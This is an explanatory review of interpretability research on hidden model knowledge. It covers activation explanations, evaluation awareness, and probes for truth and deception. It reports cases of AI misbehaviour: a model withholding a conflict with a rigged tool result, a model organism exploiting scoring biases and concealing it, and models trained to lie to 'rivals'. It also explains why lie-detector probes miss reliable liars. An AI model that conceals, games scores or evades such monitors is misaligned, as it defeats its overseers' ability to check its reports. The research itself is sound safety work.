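Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used these explanations to look for problems in its behavior. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis traced how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to the answer. An "ends in 91" feature from the original problem outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

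The best-known finding concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a fictional scenario, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but one explanation contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, the researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware in that transcript if a grading model flagged any of them. This method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

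Nobody can check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when that belief should have changed. The measure was higher on evaluations than on ordinary use. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within noise. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the measure, and subtracting the direction lowered it.

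This is good evidence that the explanations track something related to testing, but it doesn't quite establish that they track a belief. Evaluation prompts look different from ordinary ones, and an explanation might reflect that difference even if the model has drawn no conclusion from it. The experiment with the added direction avoids this problem by keeping the prompts the same, but in that experiment the researchers put the idea into the activations. The measure also missed cases. On the blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, and even explanations taken right next to such a mention showed no awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

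They also compared the method with sparse autoencoders on a model organism, which is a model that researchers train to have a fault so that they can test detection methods on it. This one, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, exploited known biases in the scoring of its answers and concealed this. AI agents using written explanations could identify the cause without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the biases, but none for the idea of exploiting a biased score. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the faulty model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations.

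### Why a fluent explanation may be false

The training doesn't require explanations to be true. If the verbalizer wrote "recipes" whenever a text was about dogs, the reconstructor could learn that "recipes" means dogs and rebuild the activations perfectly. Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Successful rebuilding shows that an explanation contains enough information to identify the activations, but not that it describes them correctly.

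In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, found that something like this happens in practice. They trained one system on the small model Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, and another whose initial guesses Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the fraction of variance explained was 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second. But only 7.6% of the first system's claims about the text were true, down from 21% at the start of training, and only 0.7% of the second's. One likely reason the systems still scored so well is that most of the variance explained comes from the last paragraph of an explanation, which usually quotes the final token. A system trained to write only that paragraph reached 0.67.

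The explanations for Opus 4.6 are much better, though far from reliable. According to the same post, 64% of their claims about the theme of a text were true, against 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Anyone can check these claims by reading the text, but a claim about what the model suspects can't be checked that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to themes, and to claims that recur at several tokens, because such claims about the text are more often true. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim made the rebuilding worse on average than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show which individual claims were true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise treats faithfulness as a property of individual claims, not of a whole explanation.

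Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, the native language of an essay's author, and the age of a blogger. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate when given explanations of its own activations than when given the text itself. The explanations therefore contained information that the model had but did not report when asked, which is what an internal reading is for. (The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the text alone, so none of this was beyond a good reader.)

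Their other results are more mixed. In a second test, they used explanations to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better design improved the scores, which they suggest may be because activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Scores for dating books and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer rose over the first 100 rounds of training and then declined, while the rebuilding kept improving. Better rebuilding therefore does not reliably indicate more useful explanations.

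Bazzani and Mossing trained for truth more directly, using another model to reward true claims and penalize false ones. Doing this during a short final stage of training improved accuracy substantially, but doing it throughout training made the explanations vague. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the rebuilding task so that the system models the whole range of activations that would fit an explanation. This slowed the growth of false claims in three families of models. Both changes help with claims that someone can check, but whether they help with other claims is an open question.

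### Predicting the answer during the reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can study when the answer becomes fixed. In *Reasoning Theater* (March 2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues gave two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, multiple-choice questions with options A to D. They trained probes on activations from partway through the reasoning to predict which option the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was correct.

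They used an attention probe, which receives the activations of every token so far instead of just one. It scores each token, turns the scores into shares with softmax, and averages the tokens' activations weighted by those shares. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 3, their shares are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, so the third token largely determines the prediction. The probe learns from examples both how to score tokens and how to make a prediction from the average.

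On DeepSeek-R1, the attention probe predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all points in the reasoning. An ordinary linear probe reached 32%, and guessing gives about 28%. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the answer is present only at certain tokens, which the attention probe learns to find. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that a model represents whether a statement is true mainly at the end of the statement. The result also means that a linear probe applied at an arbitrary point in a long text may find nothing even when the model has already settled on an answer.

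An attention probe is more powerful than a linear one, so it might be computing the answer itself from scattered clues. Boppana and colleagues argue against this by fitting the same probe to random labels, which gave 28% accuracy. This control is weak because any probe fitted to random labels should fail on new questions. Their better evidence comes from cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, these forced answers also matched the final answer well from the beginning. Another model, given only the written reasoning, could not predict the answer until later.

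DeepSeek-R1 went through all the options three times when asked what the term "New World Order" meant, although the probe's confidence in its final choice was above 90% from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved at about the same rate as the reader of the text, so the written reasoning apparently helped the model reach its answers. The contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker for GPT-OSS.

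*Reasoning Theater* calls the cases where the model settled on its answer early "performative." These cases show that written reasoning can be a poor record of when a model decided, but they don't show dishonesty, since the model may have been checking its answer. The probe predicts only what the model will say, so it can't distinguish a model that decided from the start to give a false answer from one that decided to give a true one.

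### A hidden belief with a known label

The audit of Opus 4.6 had no ground truth for what the model believed. In November 2026, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues tried to provide some in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most discussion of tests and of the symbol from the model's reasoning. They then used the symbol to label whether the model believed each prompt was part of an evaluation. When told in the instructions that the conversation was not an evaluation, the model used the symbol less than 1% of the time on every set of prompts they tested this way.

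They then tried to predict the symbol from activations taken before it appeared. They tested ten linear probes and 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words that a layer's activations are pushing the model toward. They also tested Activation Oracles, copies of the model trained to answer questions about activations. They built all of these on the original model, so none contained any information about what the symbol meant. These are the AUROCs for the best version of each, just before the model starts to reason:

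| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method recovered the hidden belief reliably. The table is probably also too favorable, because Donnelly and colleagues used the labels to pick the best versions and the best position, and nobody would have those labels for an ordinary model. The BBH scores mean little, since the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

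The label may explain some of the failure. The symbol tended to appear on prompts that looked like exam questions, but not on prompts where the original model's output included suspicions about the user's intentions. A method that detects a broader idea of being tested would score badly against such a label even if it worked. But the methods did poorly even though Donnelly and colleagues chose an easy case with conspicuous cues.

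They did not test natural language autoencoders, so their results don't contradict the audit of Opus 4.6. The audit also needed a less accurate detector, because it showed changes in average scores. A detector with an AUROC of 0.7 ranks three in ten pairs of cases wrongly, yet its average score would still rise on evaluations and fall on realistic prompts. Deciding whether a model suspected a test in one particular conversation takes a much better detector.

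### Training explanations to match internal evidence

When a model's written reasoning differs from a probe's reading of its internal state, developers can try to train the difference away. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (September 2026), using three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and three tasks. In the first, the models answered questions such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?", and a probe tested whether they represented the intermediate step, Justin Bieber. In the second, a probe estimated whether a misleading hint had influenced the answer. In the third, the models multiplied two-digit numbers, and a probe estimated whether they added up the partial products they had written or recalled the result directly.

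Hong and colleagues scored the agreement between the probe and the written reasoning on a scale where 1 is perfect. Before training, the scores ranged from 0.448 to 0.759. When the probe indicated that a hint had driven the answer, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 acknowledged the hint only 23% to 29% of the time. The researchers then trained the models to produce reasoning that agreed with the probe. The best training method for each model and task raised agreement by 25.5% on average, with little or no loss of accuracy.

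In multiplication, the training changed how the models reason. Among the cases that had moved toward agreement, corrupting the written partial products changed the output 72% of the time, compared with 29% before training. On the other two tasks, similar interventions had about the same effect as before, so the training changed the models' reports rather than their reasoning. The largest improvement in Qwen3-8B came when the model stopped naming intermediate steps that the probe had not found and stopped crediting hints that had not influenced it. That makes its reasoning more honest, but a developer looking for hidden knowledge would care more about the opposite change, in which a model starts to report something it had left out.

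The probes were right only 83% to 91% of the time on new examples, so training sometimes rewarded the model for agreeing with a wrong reading. A model could also learn to satisfy the probe without becoming more faithful. To check for this, Hong and colleagues used a second method on each task, one they had not used in training, and agreement with that method also improved. A separate check is necessary because once a developer has trained a model to agree with a probe, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the model's reasoning is honest.

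## What a disagreement means and how much the activations add

Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, while a probe on its activations gets 75% right. The probe and the model may be right about quite different questions, so overall accuracy can't establish that the model represents the truth on the extra 5% and outputs something else. Casper used these figures to introduce *Cognitive Dissonance*, a 2023 study that tested this explanation.

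### Three classes of disagreement

The researchers therefore compared the two sources one question at a time, plotting the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer against the probability that the probe assigned to it. They divided the plot into regions according to whether each source was confidently right, confidently wrong or uncertain.

Suppose the correct answer is NO. In a confabulation, either the model or the probe is uncertain. For example, the model might give NO a probability of 0.45 while the probe gives it 0.9. In what is called deception, the model is confidently wrong while the probe is confidently right, as when the model gives NO only 0.2 and the probe gives it 0.9. Heterogeneity means that the model and the probe do well on different questions, so sometimes the model gives NO 0.9 and the probe gives it 0.2.

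Deception in this sense was uncommon in the few models and datasets the researchers tested, where confabulation and heterogeneity tended to explain much more of the disagreement. Casper also described the results as roughly symmetrical, with no marked cluster of questions on which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. We should expect such a cluster if models often hid what they represented as true.

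The probes' advantage came largely from better calibration on uncertain questions. A source is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. The researchers fitted the probes on many labelled examples but gave the models none when asking them the questions. When they trained a model on the same examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe's. Casper mentioned the same result in unpublished experiments with probes fitted for consistency instead of on labels. Combining the model's probability with the probe's also improved accuracy, as we would expect if the two make different mistakes.

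The comparison with a trained model does not rule out hidden knowledge, because training may have taught the model to output something it already represented. But the comparison does show that a probe's higher accuracy is poor evidence of concealment when only the probe has learned from labelled examples.

"Deception" is also a poor name for a pattern in two probabilities. A model that lies would produce this pattern, but so would a confident model paired with a probe that is right for an unrelated reason.

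### Correct answers that a model rarely gives

The claim that models know more than they output has better support than a gap in accuracy. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked Mistral-7b-instruct 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. A probe on the model's activations selected "Blaenavon".

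The probe took its activations from the exact answer, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it separated the model's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85. A probe at the last token of the response reached 0.71, and the best logit-based score reached 0.75.

Orgad and colleagues then had the probe choose among the 30 sampled answers to each question. This raised accuracy on TriviaQA to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for the model's ordinary answer and 0.67 for a majority vote among the samples. On questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe chose the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 11% for the model's ordinary answer.

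The 53% is impressive, but it overstates the probe's general advantage over a majority vote. It comes from questions selected because a right answer was available but the majority answer was wrong, so the vote scores zero on them. On questions that the model usually got right, the probe did worse than the vote (0.89 against 0.99) because it sometimes rejected the correct majority answer. For the base version of the model, before instruction training, the probe's choices were slightly less accurate overall than the vote (0.62 against 0.65). On mathematics problems, the probe was clearly better than the vote for both versions.

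The experiment also leaves open whether the activations are needed when logits are available. Orgad and colleagues compared the probe's choices with ordinary answers, random choices and majority votes, but not with the answers that had the best logit scores. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another seldom did better than logits. The exceptions mostly involved tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts.

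### Scoring the same answers from inside and outside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the missing comparison. They define a model's knowledge of a question relative to some method of scoring answers. Take every pair made up of one correct and one incorrect answer, and count the pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

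Researchers can calculate K for any score, whether it comes from the model's outputs (an external score) or its activations (an internal score). By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

The study used three external scores. The first is the probability that the model would generate the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The second adjusts this for the answer's length. The third, called P(True), is the probability of the reply that means "correct" when the model is shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together.

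One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are some of the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
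| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probe ranks all eight correctly, while P(True) fails on three, including a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". But the probe gives every answer a probability below 0.5, so using that cut-off to check a single stated answer would reject the correct answer "Volvo" along with "BMW". Perfect knowledge in the sense of K only requires ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, which is not enough to detect false answers.

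In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. The probe gave a higher average K than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. It ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma 2.

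For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. No amount of sampling would be likely to reveal these answers. But someone has to supply the correct answer before the probe can rank it, which may be impossible for a question that nobody can answer.

The probe helped much less when the task was to choose the best of the sampled answers. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the most probable sample raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe instead raised it to 23.7%.

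Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mainly on questions that the model could answer, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one from the same model. The probe had to learn what distinguishes correct from wrong answers to the same question, and could not score well just by recognizing easy questions. But it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types as the test, while the external scores were not trained at all. Casper warned about this imbalance, which probably makes the gap look larger than it is.

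### A model that answers YES to everything

An experiment on a much smaller model shows how knowledge can be missing from a model's answers but present in its outputs. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and half were foils made by changing one element of a valid conclusion's meaning. Some foils swapped two nouns, so they contained the same words as the original.

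The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time and its answers carried no information about validity. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from foils with an AUROC of 0.964. The arguments had 30 logical structures, and Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a structure they had left out of its training.

They then looked at the step between the activations and the answer. Without any probe or training, the logit margin separated valid conclusions from foils with an AUROC of 0.887, and valid conclusions tended to have the larger margins. But a model that has to choose between the two words answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Every margin here was above zero, by 4.6 standard deviations on average, so the model would answer YES to valid conclusions and foils alike.

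Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and a foil has a margin of 2.5. The model answers YES to both because both margins are above zero, even though the valid conclusion has the higher one. Raising the cut-off from zero to about 2.93, the value that Villuri and colleagues fitted, changes the answer for the foil to NO. Changing this one number raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% on structures that they had not used to fit it. Using the median margin as the cut-off worked just as well and needed no labels, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

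In the earlier invented example of a disputed proof step, the model answered YES with a logit margin of 3.1. For Qwen3-0.6B on these questions, that margin is barely above the fitted cut-off, so it is almost no evidence for YES. If a probe disagreed with that answer, most of the disagreement would come from the offset. A margin therefore means little unless it is compared with the same model's margins on other questions in the same format.

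The format matters a great deal. Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer words and their order across five models. In the 90 versions with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the quality of the ranking changed much less. A cut-off fitted for one wording often worked badly for another. Giving the 0.6B model four worked examples moved its average margin almost exactly to zero and raised its accuracy to 81.4%, about the same accuracy as it reached with a changed cut-off. The examples seem to have helped mostly by removing the offset, since the order of the margins changed only moderately.

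The disagreement between the activations and the answers seems to be a weakness of a small model, not a tendency to agree that it learned from training for human approval. The model's base version, which had not been through that training, already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES almost every time. The offset was nearly absent from the base version of the 4B model.

The gap between the probe and the margin shrank in larger models of the same family:

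| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's free replies were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. At 8B, activations added only 0.008 to the AUROC of the margin, and the lower end of the confidence interval was almost zero.

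The figures for the 4B model also let us estimate how often the probe is right when it disagrees with the model's answer. The model answered 82 of the 1,200 questions wrongly, and the probe got 52 of those right. The probe was 95.0% accurate overall, so it made about 60 errors, 30 on questions the model also got wrong and the other 30 on questions the model got right. The two therefore disagreed on about 82 questions (the same number by coincidence), and the probe was right on 52 of them, or 63%. That is better than chance but hardly justifies trusting the probe over the answer, even though this probe was trained on questions of exactly the same kind.

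Even the high AUROCs overstate how much logic the probe detects. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so that the model could not tell what followed from them, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817. Many foils, especially negated ones, sound implausible on their own. On foils that swapped the roles of two things without changing the words, the probe fell to 0.592 without the premises and reached 0.915 with them, which is much better evidence that the model had inferred something from the premises.

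### Telling miscalibration, concealment and absence apart

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may carry no information about the truth. In miscalibration, the logit margin ranks the questions well, but an offset puts every margin on the same side of zero. In concealment, the activations contain the verdict but the margin does not reflect it. In absence, neither contains a verdict that a linear probe can find.

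The AUROC of the margin and the AUROC of a probe, both measured on questions with known answers, distinguish these cases. A high AUROC for the margin indicates miscalibration, which a new cut-off fixes. If the margin's AUROC is near 0.5 and the probe's is high, the verdict is concealed, and recovering it requires access to the activations. If both are near 0.5, the verdict is absent and cannot be recovered.

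The comparison is natural because the logit margin is itself a linear readout. It is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, where the weights are the difference between the YES and NO rows of the matrix that produces the logits. Concealment means that this weighted sum misses a direction that a probe can find. In the 0.6B model, the margin's direction separated valid conclusions from foils about 75% as well as the probe's direction did. In the 4B model, the two directions did equally well. By this measure, the 0.6B model had serious miscalibration and mild concealment.

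To check that the method doesn't find hidden verdicts everywhere, Villuri and colleagues had the 0.6B model judge whether a stated final position was correct for an ant moving around a grid. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. The model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to no signal. For paths of two or three moves, they reached 0.587 and 0.704. The model seems to have partly worked out the short paths, but much of that information did not reach the logits.

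Real cases can thus fall between the three types, and at least one falls outside them. When the answer options were letters instead of words, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but backwards. Moving the cut-off could not have fixed its answers. "Absence" also means only that a linear probe did not find the verdict, and the model may still represent it in some other form.

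A larger practical difficulty is that both measurements require knowing the correct answers. Researchers can diagnose a model on questions they can check, but the diagnosis may not hold for similar questions they can't check. It may not even hold for a reworded version of the same question, because the offset changes with the wording of the prompt.

### What the visible answer gives away

The YES-or-NO format was deliberate. When a model writes freely, its text may show that it has gone wrong, and a probe can then succeed by detecting the same signs in the activations.

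Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions themselves, then trained a classifier using only ten visible features of each answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4B model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking and 0.970 under lenient marking. Probes on the activations reached 0.818 and 0.837, and adding them to the visible features brought no improvement. The models tended to fail by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a reader could notice without examining the activations.

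The activations may have contained other information, but a probe's score in such a setting can't show that they did. This problem is common. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and that response length often detects errors as well as more sophisticated methods do. Garg's wording-only classifiers raised the same worry about datasets of true and false statements.

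The fairest test uses a trained classifier for the outputs as well as for the activations. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on everything they could collect from outside the model: the text of the question and answer, token scores, stated confidence, and agreement between repeated samples. They then added the activations and measured how much the classifier improved.

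A probe's score on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to outside information. In one task, models had to recall identifiers from catalogues of security weaknesses and attack techniques, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. For Llama-3.1-8B, activations alone reached an AUROC of 0.915, but the outside information alone reached 0.971, and adding the activations raised this only to 0.975. On multiple-choice questions about security, activations alone reached just 0.792, but adding them to the outside information raised the AUROC more, from 0.769 to 0.808.

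The contrast arises partly because the identifiers in the recall task already revealed most of the errors, leaving little room for improvement. The gain also depended on how thoroughly Li and colleagues used the outside information. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, including the full text of the response reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039.

A probe can also add information without revealing private knowledge. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, passed text written by one model through another and fitted a detector on the second model's activations. This detector located the beginnings of false passages as well as, or better than, a detector fitted on the first model's own activations, in some cases even when the second model was smaller. If a different model's activations work as well, the signal may come from the text and general knowledge, and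 the first model need not have represented its own error.

Agreement between a probe and an answer also doesn't rule out an error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on real associations with the subject from those that don't. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago draws on his real link to the city. The model produces such errors through much the same internal process as correct answers, so detectors tend to miss them. Errors without such a link are easier to detect, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93. A disagreement may therefore often mean that the model was guessing, which is useful to know but doesn't identify the right answer.

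### Why the estimates of hidden knowledge differ

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. Gekhman and colleagues found a gap of 40% between the activations and the best score from the outputs. The offset can't explain this difference. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it has no effect on K or on AUROC. The figure to compare with 40% is the gap between the probe and the margin, which in relative terms is about 9% for the 0.6B model and 1% for the 8B model. (The comparison is rough, because K ranks answers to a single question, while these AUROCs rank different questions against each other.)

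Model size doesn't explain the difference either. The models in *Inside-Out* had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the gap should have been tiny if it shrank as models got larger.

The tasks probably explain much of it. Villuri and colleagues put all the premises in the prompt, and their larger models judged over 90% of the conclusions correctly. The margin had an AUROC of 0.98, so a probe could add almost nothing. Gekhman and colleagues chose obscure facts, and the models answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly. The activations also added more on the short paths in the ant task and the multiple-choice questions about security, which left room for improvement too. A probe seems most useful when a model has partial knowledge, and least useful when it has either thorough knowledge or none.

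Some of the 40% may also come from a weak measure of what the outputs contain. For P(True), the models in *Inside-Out* had to reply with the letter A or B, and Gekhman and colleagues compared only the scores of those two letters, so ranking answers by P(True) is the same as ranking them by a logit margin. Villuri and colleagues found that margins can be badly wrong with labels of this kind. P(True) was still the best of the three external scores in every setting, so it can't have failed completely, but it may have understated what the outputs contained. To test this, one could score the same answers again with words instead of letters, and train a classifier on all the external scores using the same 2,000 labelled questions used to train the probe.

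For a yes-or-no question about a step in a proof, the results of Villuri and colleagues are more relevant, because the task is to judge a given claim rather than retrieve an obscure name. They suggest that someone with access to the logits should first compare the margin with those of similar questions, which takes little effort and may explain the disagreement. But their proofs were synthetic and short, and the 8B model could judge nearly all of them. A step that the model can only partly follow would be more like the ant's short paths, where the activations clearly contained more information than the logits.

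## Whether the probe reads the truth and the model uses it

A probe that outperforms the logit margin uses extra information in the activations, but that information might not represent truth, and the model's answers might not depend on it.

If the probe has learned a property other than truth, its disagreement with the model's stated answer isn't evidence that the answer is false. If the probe has learned truth but the model computes its answer from something else, the probe may still help someone find the right answer, but the disagreement doesn't show that the model concealed anything.

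### When "true" and "expected" are the same label

Researchers often fit probes on conversations in which the model is supposed to tell the truth, so the true answer is always also the answer the model is expected to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a simple game in which the two can differ. The prompt sets an "access flag" to 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model should give an ally the real value and a rival the other one. The prompt also assigns a random letter to each value, so no letter always goes with the same value.

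| User | Flag | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the ally conversations, the flag and the expected answer are identical, so a probe fitted to either one gets the same activations and labels and ends up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More ally conversations wouldn't separate the two probes, because the labels would match in those too.

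A simplified model shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the activations contain two numbers, t for the flag and a for the expected answer, and the probe's score is ut + va. In ally conversations, the score is u + v when the flag is 1 and 0 when it is 0, so any positive weights separate the two cases perfectly. In rival conversations, the score is u when the flag is 1 and v when it is 0. The probe therefore ranks every rival conversation correctly by the flag if u = 0.6 and v = 0.4, but backwards if u = 0.4 and v = 0.6. Both probes would rank held-back ally conversations perfectly, so testing on those conversations would not reveal the difference.

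### Why the two AUROCs add up to one

In rival conversations, the expected answer is always the opposite of the flag. Both AUROCs therefore use the same pairs, each made up of one conversation with the flag at 1 and one with the flag at 0, but they require opposite members of the pair to score higher. Every pair that counts toward one AUROC counts against the other, and a tie counts as half for both. So for a probe fitted on ally conversations and tested on rival ones:

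AUROC(expected answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

Suppose four rival conversations have flags of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the probe scores them 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. There are four ways to pair a conversation flagged 1 with one flagged 0. The conversation flagged 1 scores higher in only one of these pairs (0.3 against 0.2), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. In the other three pairs, the conversation with an expected answer of 1 scores higher, so the AUROC for the expected answer is 0.75.

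This follows arithmetically from the labels and holds for any model. A very low score for truth is therefore also a very high score for the expected answer.

### 0.006 against 1.000

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing the game, until it answered falsely in every rival conversation tested. At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally conversations had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival conversations across three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation, with the flag's real value as the label, reached 1.000 on the same activations.

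The flag was still perfectly readable, so the 0.006 does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. In four of the trained models, the cosine between the two probes' directions was between 0.53 and 0.59, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. The better probe was therefore more than the first one with its signs reversed.

The ally-fitted probes had reached 1.000 at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. Someone with only ally conversations could not have known which layers to trust, because the probes looked perfect on those conversations at both.

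The reversal is common but not inevitable. Two other trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag was, and their ally-fitted probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969. Among the recorded models that were truthful to allies at least 98% of the time and false to rivals at least 99% of the time, no such probe scored above 0.056 at the last layer. The probe did worst, in other words, on the reliable liars that a monitor most needs to catch. (A Gemma model that had only been told to deceive, and did so 80% of the time, also produced a score of 0.015, so perfect lying isn't required.)

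In this experiment, the prompt contained the value of the flag, so the successful probe may have read a leftover copy of the prompt instead of anything the model had concluded. That probe also had about 700 training examples, compared with about 350 for the ally-fitted one. Jayabahu did not compare them on equal amounts of data, so some of the improvement may come from the extra examples. Fitting on both kinds of conversation also requires labelled examples of the model answering falsely, which nobody has for a model that hasn't been caught doing so.

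Jayabahu addressed the first limit with a version in which the model had to infer the flag. The prompt might give the lengths of two queues, 74 and 21 items, and a rule that the flag is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. When the prompt stated the flag, it was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the later layers contained the model's inference rather than a copy of the prompt. But models deceived rivals only some of the time on this version, and three attempts to train a model to lie reliably on it failed. The contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 therefore still comes from the easier version, in which the prompt states the flag.

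*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports a similar fix using ordinary facts. An improved version of the standard truth probe scored only 0.105 on a test of whether a probe confuses truth with compliance. Adding "forced-opposite" questions about cities and translations to the training data raised this score to 1.000 and the score on personas that contradict the facts from 0.899 to 0.981. These results make it less likely that the problem is specific to one artificial game.

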